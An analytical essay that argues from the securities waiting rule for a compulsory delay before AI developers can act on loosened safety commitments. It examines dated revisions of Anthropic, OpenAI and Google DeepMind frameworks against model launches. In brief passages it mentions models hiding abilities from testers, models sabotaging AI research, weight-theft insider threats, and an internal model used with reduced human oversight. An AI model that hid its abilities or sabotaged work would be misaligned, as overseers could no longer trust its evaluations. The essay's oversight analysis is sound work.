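# Cooling-off periods for changed Rule 10b5-1 trading plans as a model for limiting insider-timed loosening of AI safety commitments

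## Trading plans, AI safety frameworks and the timing problem

An executive who schedules sales of company shares in advance is in a similar position to an AI developer that publishes limits on what it will train or release. Both set rules for their own later conduct, and both know things that outsiders do not, such as next month's earnings or the test results of an unreleased model. Unless somebody prevents it, both can also change their rules just before following them would put them at a disadvantage, which leaves outsiders relying on commitments that last only while they are easy to keep.

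The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities markets, has tackled this problem for executives. Its Rule 10b5-1 can give executives legal protection for share sales that they fix ahead of time in a written trading plan. Since 27 February 2023, that protection has required a cooling-off period, a wait of some months between adopting a plan and making the first trade under it. The wait starts again if the executive changes the plan's main terms. AI developers, by contrast, can largely revise at will their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Whether a compulsory wait could help for AI developers too depends on how the securities rule works and how closely the two situations resemble each other.

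### Insider trading and the awareness standard

Insider trading, in US law, means buying or selling a company's shares on the basis of material nonpublic information when this betrays somebody to whom the trader owes a duty of trust. Material nonpublic information is information not yet public that a reasonable investor would think important, such as a lost customer or a takeover bid. According to Rule 10b5-1 (*Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), a trader may owe the duty to the company that issued the shares (the issuer), to its shareholders, or to whoever supplied the information. A finance chief who sells ahead of bad results, for example, breaches her duty to shareholders, while a lawyer who trades on a client's merger plans breaches a duty to the client. Anyone under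 such a duty must disclose the information or abstain from trading. Executives can rarely publish company secrets on their own authority, so they usually have to abstain.

Congress never defined insider trading. Courts developed the offence case by case from a 1934 statute's ban on deceptive devices in securities trading, and for decades they left open how closely the trade had to be connected to the information. An executive might decide in January to sell shares for a house deposit, hear bad news about the company in February, and sell in March as she had planned. She has a good defence if prosecutors must show that she used the news, but none if they need only show that she knew it. In the years just before 2000, three federal appeals courts considered the question and reached different results.

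When the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in August 2000, it chose an awareness standard, under which anyone who knows material nonpublic information when they trade counts as having traded "on the basis of" it. The SEC reasoned that people who know something important inevitably use it when they make a trading decision. Some commenters had wanted awareness to create only a presumption of use, which the trader could rebut, but the SEC refused because it thought a flat test would be clearer. The accuser must still prove intent to deceive as a separate element.

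Awareness also covers more than actual knowledge. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), which later tightened the rule, cites appeals-court decisions under which people also count as aware if they deliberately avoid finding out that what they know is important and still secret, or recklessly fail to notice this.

Horwich (2024), in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid*, argues that critical parts of the rule are unlawful, partly because the SEC exceeded its rulemaking authority. In 2022 the SEC defended the awareness standard by citing appeals-court rulings that had deferred to it under the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in June 2024. The awareness standard is still in force, but its legal basis is weaker than a quarter-century of use might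 suggest. Executives accept the waiting period because they want protection from that standard, so they would have less reason to accept it if a court struck the standard down.

### Why executives have trading plans

The awareness standard is hard on senior executives because they nearly always have some inside information. Companies pay them heavily in shares and options, and they eventually want to sell some to cover taxes or school fees, or to diversify. The SEC acknowledged in 2022 that corporate insiders "are often aware" of material nonpublic information. Without exceptions, the standard could prevent a chief executive from trading the company's shares for most of the year.

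The agency saw this coming in 2000 and paired the standard with an affirmative defence, meaning a set of conditions which, if the accused proves them, defeats the charge. The conditions run roughly as follows:

- Before learning the information, the person signed a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade for them, or adopted a written plan.
- The arrangement fixed the amount, price and date of the trades, or contained a formula for working them out, or else gave the person no further influence over them.
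- The trade that took place followed the arrangement.
- The person entered into the arrangement in good faith and not as a way round the insider trading ban.

In 2000, the SEC illustrated a trading plan with the example of an employee who has a child at college. She sets up a plan to exercise her stock options and sell the shares one month before each tuition bill is due, with the amount sold based on the size of the bill. By the time of a sale, she may well have learned that the company is having a very bad quarter. The sale still goes ahead on the terms she set before she knew, so the knowledge doesn't affect it.

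The defence depends on what the executive knows when she adopts the plan, rather than when she trades. If she had no inside information in January, she can trade under the plan in June even if she has learned some since. This is sensible so long as she really had none in January. But an outsider can seldom check that, and until 2023 the rule set no minimum gap between adopting a plan and trading under it.

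Suppose the finance chief of a software company learns on the morning of 1 March 2021 that its largest customer is leaving. The company will announce this with its quarterly results on 22 April. At eleven o'clock she signs a trading plan instructing her broker to sell 50,000 shares at the market price that afternoon, and the broker sells them at $40 each. After the announcement the price falls to $30. She has avoided a $500,000 loss, and she has a dated, written plan that matches the sale.

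Her defence should fail, because she knew about the customer when she signed the plan, and the old rule already protected only insiders who signed without such knowledge. But somebody has to become suspicious enough to bring a case, and outsiders see only a plan followed by a trade that complies with it. The SEC acknowledged in 2022 that outside parties find it difficult to tell whether an insider had such knowledge when signing.

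If the wait outlasts the April announcement, she can still sign the plan on 1 March, but her broker will sell at about $30, the same price as everyone else. The main attraction of a cooling-off period is that it can take the profit out of the abuse without anyone having to prove what the insider knew or when. Many companies imposed waits on their own executives before the SEC required one. The SEC inferred that these companies had found a blanket wait more workable than establishing, case by case, whether an executive had inside information.

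One survey that the SEC cited found that insiders at 51% of S&P 500 companies used the plans in 2015. When the SEC (2022) announced the new rules, Gary Gensler, its chair at the time, said that courts, commenters and members of Congress had told the agency that insiders were using the defence as cover for opportunistic trades. The agency's Investor Advisory Committee had asked for guardrails in September 2021.

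The SEC adopted its amendments on 14 December 2022, and they took effect on 27 February 2023. They introduced a cooling-off period for directors and officers and a shorter one for everyone else except the issuer. Directors and officers must now certify in the plan itself that they know of no material nonpublic information and are acting in good faith. The amendments restrict overlapping plans, limit people to one single-trade plan in any twelve months, and extend the duty of good faith beyond signing the plan to carrying it out. A change to the amount, price or timing of the trades now counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one. Companies must also report each quarter on their directors' and officers' trading arrangements, describe their insider trading policies once a year, and list option awards that fall close to major announcements. Insiders must tick a box on their trade reports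 when a trade was made under a plan, and must report gifts of shares sooner than before.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks have different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, but their contents are broadly alike. The developer names levels of dangerous ability, promises to test whether its models have reached them, and states what it will do if they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment for governments, describes many of these promises as "if-then commitments".

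Under the version of Anthropic's policy that applied in early February 2026, for example, if a model crossed a set threshold for automating AI research, the company had to describe the most pressing risks of that model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. That month, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of policy changes that its new model had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. So the developer wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided whether the rule applied. The thresholds are also no longer remote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

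The developer also decides when to change the document. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required its board to approve changes after consulting a trust that the company had set up as a check on itself, but that process is still internal to the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, observes that no external body could object to a May 2025 revision or demand a justification for it. The study also identifies a steady pressure towards weaker promises, because rivals can undercut a developer that spends money on safety.

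There are good reasons to let developers revise their safety frameworks. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would prove informative, and a framework that nobody could amend would lock in early mistakes. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and expects to keep changing it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, is the ninth since September 2023, and five of the nine date from 2026. Some of these revisions tightened oversight or clarified wording. The worry is about loosening, which means changing the text so that the developer can do something it previously forbade, or do it sooner or with fewer safeguards.

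The law has begun to regulate this process, but only lightly. As Zhu explains, California requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they materially modify it, to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. Neither deadline delays the change itself. A developer can loosen a commitment, act on the looser version and explain the change afterwards, which is the reverse of the order that a cooling-off period imposes. Developers also still mostly decide the core of a framework, which is what abilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require.

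### The argument for a waiting rule

The case for carrying the securities rule over to AI can be put as five premises.

1. AI developers hold inside knowledge: they know things about a coming model's abilities, its test results or its launch date that the public does not.
2. They time some of their loosening by that knowledge.
3. A compulsory wait between announcing a loosened commitment and acting on it would remove the gain from such timing.
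4. Somebody can enforce the wait.
5. The costs of the wait are acceptable.

If all five premises hold, developers should have to wait before loosened safety commitments take effect. The following sections test the premises against the record of the securities rule and dated changes to AI frameworks.

The premises call for different kinds of evidence. The second needs evidence of why developers loosen their commitments when they do, as well as how often. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across successive versions of the frameworks and classed 230 of them, or 75%, as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. Language models did much of that coding, and no second person checked it independently. Even a perfect count of this kind would not explain the timing. A developer might loosen a promise because a launch is near, or because it has learned that the promise was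 pointless.

The analogy depends most on the third premise. An executive profits because the person buying her shares does not know what she knows, so the profit disappears once the news is public. A developer that loosens a commitment gains permission to go ahead with a model, and that permission may be just as valuable after everyone has heard about the model. For the premise to hold, the waiting period has to do more than let information become public. For instance, it could give critics, customers or regulators time to respond while the old commitment still binds.

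Enforcement also seems different, because the SEC can make executives wait by controlling a legal defence they want, while a developer revising its framework faces no charge that it needs to defend against. Someone also has to notice the change. Zhu found that when developers published some account of what they had changed in a revision, those accounts did not specifically identify 252 of 392 material changes. Even if mentioning the general kind of commitment affected is counted as enough, they missed 118.

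A waiting period would delay sensible changes along with self-serving ones, and the two can be hard to tell apart. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its model tests from three months to six in 2024, it said the aim was to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The change loosened the commitment on paper, but a waiting rule would have to either delay it or exempt it before anyone knew whether it made people less safe.

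## What AI developers know before the public, and when they have loosened commitments

A developer's inside knowledge of a coming model includes training results, test results, the readiness of safeguards and the launch date. The developer learns these at different times, and may have some of them months before the public does and others only days before.

Developers first learn what a new model can do from training results. The longest stage of building a model is usually pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and engineers can measure its abilities during this stage. Anthropic relied on such measurements in the version of its policy that applied from May 2025 to February 2026, promising to compare models in pretraining with existing ones and to pause if a new model needed stronger security than the company had. Developers can have these results months before the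 public sees the model. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

Developers next test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Under its March 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing, and decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, within about a month of the model becoming "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. Other developers may work faster. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Rushed testing is bad for safety, but it also gives the developer less time to change its commitments in light of the results.

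Developers also know whether their safeguards are ready, and this can stay secret the longest of the four. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding descriptions of the stricter protections it was building, and it activated them in May 2025. During those seven months, outsiders could read the plan without knowing how much of the work was done, which only insiders could see.

A developer chooses its launch date and can make it earlier or later, so what it knows about the date is partly what it intends to do. A finance chief also knows when quarterly results are due, but usually can't change the date.

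A developer gains most from changing its safety framework when a test result is worrying and a safeguard is not ready, because the existing text would then delay a launch.

### The gap between internal and released models in late 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some of Mills's more than two dozen sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop altogether.

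In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anonymous employees who fear the technology have a reason to stress how far ahead it is, but some of the evidence is public. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Outsiders can infer from this that the internal models are stronger than the released ones, but not how they scored on a weapons test or when the companies plan to release them.

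Developers do disclose some of this knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models and assesses a system that it calls only "Model 2". The information may still be out of date, because Anthropic changed its policy in July to let such reports describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of Anthropic's share prospectus. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report released with the model) that this model did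 not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. Only people who could see that research had the information to make the statement in the prospectus.

Inside knowledge can also make a developer more cautious. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026),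 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The first premise, that developers know things before the public does, therefore looks secure. The second, that they sometimes use this knowledge to time the loosening of their commitments, is much harder to show.

### Anthropic redefines the insider, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 includes a security standard that requires the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal a model's weights. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed which of its own employees it had to protect the weights against under that standard.

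Both versions of the policy list internal employees among the attackers to guard against, but a footnote to those words changed. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new one, it promised controls against "basic insider risk", except from "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as somebody who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so an employee with the right permissions counts as sophisticated regardless of skill. The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders also overlap, since an employee who has no access but could request it fits both.

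Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly the day after the launch. He pointed out that nobody outside knew how many employees could get such access, and guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals without the original standard, because criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. His more serious worry was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its own policy before the edit, since there seemed to be no reason to lower the standard a week before it came into force if the company's security already met it.

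Anthropic called the edit "a minor revision" in its public log. In the policy's changelog, it gave a reason for each danger that ASL-3 addresses. It said the weapons danger arises when many people get an unguarded model, which is likelier to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly alter that risk. It said the danger from models that automate AI research lies mainly in sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require theft. Greenblatt disagreed with both points. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread, and that a stolen model that can do research could speed up a less careful developer.

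Even if Anthropic's reasons are good, they do not explain the date, because they would have been equally good in March, when the company last revised the policy, or in June.

By 14 May, Anthropic almost certainly knew that Opus 4 was likely to need ASL-3. Its policy required it to test the model, write up the results, have the chief executive and another senior officer decide, and share the decision with the board before going ahead, and those steps are hard to fit into eight days. Outsiders don't know the state of the company's security on 13 May. Greenblatt himself listed innocent possibilities, such as that Anthropic had been meeting the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. The policy allowed temporary measures if they gave the same level of assurance.

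Anthropic also loosened a second commitment before the same launch, which has had less attention. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, explaining in the changelog that the promise added unnecessary complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Obsolete reported that Opus 4 had then launched without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests that the promise entailed. Asked about this, a spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time, and said it had "a defined process" involving the board and an outside trust. The remark was about the ASL-4 promise, but the same process covers the insider edit. Anthropic withdrew the promise 52 days before it would have come due with Opus 4, so a review limited to edits made in the two weeks before a launch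 would miss it.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. It had released GPT-4.1 to developers the day before the second version, and it released o3 and o4-mini, then its strongest reasoning models, the day after. OpenAI described their release in the system card as its first launch under the new version.

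The revision loosened some commitments. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous ability and left it to other company policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirmed that circumstances had changed and publicly disclosed the adjustment. But the revision also set clearer criteria for deciding which risks to track and listed several new research areas, including models that hide their abilities from testers.

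There is less reason for suspicion here than with Anthropic, although the gap was one day rather than eight. The 2023 framework let OpenAI release any model that scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. Earlier models such as o1 and GPT-4.5 had scored medium for persuasion. Unless o3 was far more persuasive, the old framework would have allowed its release, and OpenAI gained little by dropping the persuasion category when it did. OpenAI also did not use the new clause about rivals to release o3, because it judged the model to be below the high threshold in every category it still tracked.

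OpenAI also had less private information to exploit. It had shown o3's benchmark results on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the launch, and in early April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model would arrive within a couple of weeks. The public had not seen the results of the final safety tests. A simpler explanation for the new framework's date is that OpenAI wanted it in place for the next big launch so that it could write a single system card under the new rules, which would be convenient even for a company with nothing to hide.

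### Version 3.0 and the model already in use

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026 is the largest loosening of the three. In earlier versions, Anthropic's central promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Most of the stricter measures are among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

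Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will wait until it can match them. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless.

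The old promise also had an exception. A footnote to version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 made that exception nearly the rule. The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but said it wanted to prepare for it.

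In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it first made an early version of the model available for internal use on 24 February, after a review of its alignment. Version 3.0 took effect the same day. The public learned how strong the model was 42 days later, on 7 April, when Anthropic published the card, introducing the model as its most capable to date and describing a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. In the meantime staff had come to use it "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models, according to a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

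The matching dates are weaker evidence than they look. A policy of this size takes more than a day to rewrite, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal that the company set on 19 February for the safety roadmap that came with the new version. The model also existed before the 24th, since the company must have trained and reviewed it before giving it to staff. The rewrite and the model were therefore in progress together for some time, and Anthropic knew a good deal about the model while it was deciding what to promise.

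Whether the model prompted the rewrite depends on what the old policy would have required. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Only the next thresholds up required more. One covered help for state weapons programmes, and the other covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, roughly two years' worth in one. Anthropic expected both to require the stricter ASL-4 security, whose details it had not yet worked out. If Mythos Preview was about to cross either threshold, the old promise would have forced a pause, and the rewrite removed that promise.

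The later record is some evidence against this, at least for the acceleration threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.2, still had not crossed the successor to that threshold. This is not conclusive, because Anthropic had reworded the threshold in both April and July. In April it resolved an ambiguity by saying that AI must double the pace of overall progress in AI abilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if only AI tools were keeping it from slowing much more. Both edits made the threshold harder to reach than some readers had supposed. Even so, Anthropic announced in November that the company as a whole had met it.

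In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. The 30 days run from the company's determination, not from first use, so the 42 days before the Mythos card do not prove a breach. They do suggest how long a developer can know about a strong model before its own rule requires it to disclose anything.

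### Setting the revisions against the launches

Critics chose these cases because the dates looked bad, so the cases cannot show how common such timing is. For a fairer check, the table covers the main revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from October 2024 to early April 2026, whatever their timing, but leaves out the first edition of each framework. A launch here means the first time a developer gave anyone outside the company a new or upgraded leading model, even if only selected partners received it, as with Mythos Preview.

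| Date of revision | Framework | Direction | Developer's next launch | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Mixed | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Mixed | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | 1 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Mixed | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Mixed | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
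| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Looser | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Tighter | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 57 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Mixed | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Mixed | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 5 |

The versions labeled "mixed" vary widely. In version 2.0, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research but downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided, so that reaching it would lead only to more testing. Version 3.0 counts as mixed because it dropped the promise to pause but introduced regular public risk reports, though many readers would say the lost promise outweighs the reports. In version 3.1, the company narrowed the research threshold and stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever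 it saw fit.

Anthropic revised its policy three more times by July 2026. In April it tightened the policy by letting its outside trust request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In July it redefined the research threshold and narrowed access to completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200.

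Five of the eight revisions in the table came within 14 days before a launch. How unusual that is depends on how often developers launch models. If launches came exactly 60 days apart, a revision on a random date would have a 14/60, or about 23%, chance of falling in one of those 14-day windows. On average, about two of eight such revisions would fall there, and five or more would do so only about 2% of the time.

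Launches came faster in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February and Mythos Preview on 7 April. Of the 96 days from 1 January to 6 April, 40 fell within 14 days before one of these launches, counting days in both February windows once. A revision made on a random day in that period would therefore have had a 42% chance of looking suspiciously close to a launch. At that rate, between three and four of eight revisions would be expected to fall in these windows. Five or more would do so about 20% of the time, so that result would not be remarkable. If launches came every 30 days, the chance for a single revision would be 47%. If they came every fortnight, it would be 100%, because every day would be within 14 days before a launch.

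| Launch pace | Chance that a random revision falls in the 14 days before a launch | Expected number out of eight | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 days | 23% | 1.9 | 2% |
| Anthropic, January to early April 2026 | 42% | 3.3 | 20% |

The slower pace is probably the better guide for most of the table, which would make the clustering look real. But the count depends on which releases qualify as major launches, and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental Gemini don't obviously qualify. Without them, the next launches are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 132 days after Anthropic's revision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49 days after Google DeepMind's. Three of the eight revisions are then close to a launch, and at the 60-day pace chance alone would produce at least that many about 28% of the time. The window length is also arbitrary. A seven-day window would exclude the insider edit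 of May 2025, which is the most suspicious of the eight on its merits. The eight revisions are also not independent, since five come from one company and two pairs each share a launch.

More importantly, the table shows that revisions in general cluster, whereas the second premise is about loosening. Only one revision is plainly looser and one plainly tighter. Their timing, at 8 and 57 days respectively, fits the premise, but two data points can't support much.

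Developers have also released models without first revising their safety policies. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without changing its policy. OpenAI did not revise its first framework for 16 months, during which it released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. If developers loosen commitments so that they can release models, they do so for a minority of models, as one would expect if the commitments rarely prevented a release.

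The share of dates that fall close to a launch by chance may now be dropping again. If Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, launches will be further apart, so loosening a commitment just before the next one would be stronger evidence of deliberate timing than the same edit in early 2026.

### Opportunism or repair

Developers may also edit their frameworks near launches because they test them by applying them to new models, and this is when they discover that a threshold is vague or a deadline unworkable. The timing of an edit alone may therefore not distinguish a company fixing an honest mistake from one clearing the way for its next product.

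Anthropic's October 2024 revision looks largely like an attempt to fix problems with the old policy. Alongside the new version, Anthropic published a list of times it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. In the new version, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin, saying that its methods could not predict one with confidence. These changes loosened the policy's text a week before a launch, but they correspond to problems the company had disclosed.

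The February 2026 rewrite shares some of these features. It came 19 days after the launch of Opus 4.6 and six weeks before the next launch. Tests of Opus 4.6 had led Anthropic to warn that the research threshold was increasingly hard to rule out. But a vague threshold does not explain why the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic attributed that change to rivals' behaviour, and said the problem was still hypothetical.

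The drafting history would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Unlike publication dates, it would show when somebody first proposed the change and which test results the company had by then. The timing is probably innocent if the proposal to narrow the insider standard dates from January 2025, before anyone had tested Opus 4, but probably not if it dates from the week in which a security review found a gap.

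It would also help to know whether the old commitment would have blocked or delayed the next model. OpenAI's old commitment appears not to have done either. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the text before its insider edit would have. The ASL-4 promise would have, at least on paper, because it was due when the model launched. A developer could answer this question by publishing an assessment of its unreleased models under the old text whenever it loosens a commitment.

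Whether a company later restores a standard may also show why it loosened it. If its safeguards were late, it could restore the standard once they were ready, but it would have no reason to if it thought the standard was mistaken. Anthropic said in the May 2025 footnote that it would strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels, but it gave no date.

Most of this evidence is in internal drafts, test logs and board papers, which until recently only employees could have compared. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. If that access includes policy drafts, an evaluator could check whether a change was proposed before or after the test results came in and report the answer without revealing anything about the model.

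## How the waiting period runs and why it lasts 90 to 120 days

An evaluator who compares policy drafts with test logs is trying to find out what a developer knew when it changed its commitments. The SEC designed the waiting period so that it would matter less what an executive knew when she signed her trading plan. By the time she can trade, that information should be public or out of date. How often this works depends on how long she waits and what the company publishes in the meantime.

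### The formula and a worked example

A director or officer who adopts a trading plan has to wait until the later of two dates:

- 90 days after she adopts the plan
- two business days after the company files the quarterly or annual report for the quarter in which she adopted it

Directors and officers must wait until 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter of adoption, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Everyone else waits 30 days, except the company itself, which doesn't have to wait. A director or officer who changes the plan's main terms must start the wait again. One who trades early loses the affirmative defence, though trading early is not an offence in itself.

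For example, a chief executive might adopt a plan on 1 February 2027 at a large company whose financial year matches the calendar year. The company files its report for January to March on the deadline, Monday 10 May, 40 days after the quarter ends. Ninety days from 1 February is 2 May, and two business days after the report is 12 May. Her wait ends on the later of these dates, 12 May, after 100 days. The 120-day cap has no effect because it would fall on 1 June.

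Her first trade can take place on Thursday 13 May. SEC staff confirmed that when a company files on a Monday, trading can start on the Thursday (Titera, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Another Batch of SEC Staff Guidance on Rule 10b5-1 Amendments*). If the company files after 5:30 p.m. Eastern Time that Monday, the filing counts as made on Tuesday and trading can start on Friday.

When in the quarter the executive adopts the plan determines which part of the formula applies. With the same report on 10 May, three plans would run as follows.

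| Plan adopted | 90 days after adoption | Two business days after report | 120-day cap | Wait ends | Length in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | 4 April | 12 May | 4 May | 4 May | 120 |
| 1 February 2027 | 2 May | 12 May | 1 June | 12 May | 100 |
| 1 March 2027 | 30 May | 12 May | 29 June | 30 May | 90 |

In the January case, the wait ends six days before the company files its report. This gap is less serious than it looks, because on 4 January the executive can know very little about a quarter that has just begun. She may well know the unpublished results for the previous year, but a large company has to file those by about the start of March, before the wait ends.

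### What each part is for

The part of the waiting period linked to the report addresses the most common kind of inside information. Directors and officers often see preliminary quarterly figures before the public does, and the SEC wanted those figures to come out before trading began. It chose the formal report as the trigger, although companies usually announce their earnings earlier. Two commenters argued that the report contains nothing new and material once the company has announced its earnings. The SEC disagreed and cited research showing that these reports move share prices even after an announcement. It also cited an older study that found this effect for annual reports but not for quarterly ones.

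The two business days give outsiders time to read the report. Some commenters thought one day was enough. The SEC replied that investors may struggle to obtain and analyse the full details that quickly, and that under a next-day rule some executives could trade within minutes of the information reaching the market.

The fixed 90 days cover inside information that doesn't follow the reporting calendar, such as news of a merger or a senior executive's departure. In one study the SEC cites, 25% of the price changes came from corporate news other than earnings. A wait tied only to the next financial results could also be as short as two or three days if the executive signed the plan just before the results came out.

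Neither part guarantees that a secret will be public when trading starts. Merger talks, for example, can last longer than 90 days. In such cases, outsiders' only protection is the older condition that the executive had no material nonpublic information when she adopted the plan.

### How long inside information keeps its value

Researchers measure how long inside information stays useful by looking for abnormal returns, which are gains or losses on a share beyond what market movements would predict. If shares keep doing unusually badly after insiders sell them, the sellers probably had inside information. If the effect disappears for sales made long enough after a plan's adoption, the information is probably out of date by then.

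David Larcker and colleagues studied sales under trading plans between January 2016 and May 2020. According to the SEC's summary of their findings, abnormal returns persisted on average for up to 60 days after adoption, and for 120 days or more under single-trade plans, which made up about half of the sample. Trades within 30 days of adoption were about 50% larger than trades made at least six months after it. Larcker's team concluded that the data supported a wait of four to six months, but they did not consider whether that would still be true if the SEC also restricted single-trade plans, which it later did.

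Two Wall Street Journal reporters, Tom McGinty and Mark Maremont, also found abnormal returns in the first 60 days after adoption. Over the first 90 days, two of their three statistical methods showed abnormal returns. Taylan Mavruk and Nejat Seyhun estimated that the information insiders traded on kept its value for three to six months on average, and suggested a waiting period of about that length.

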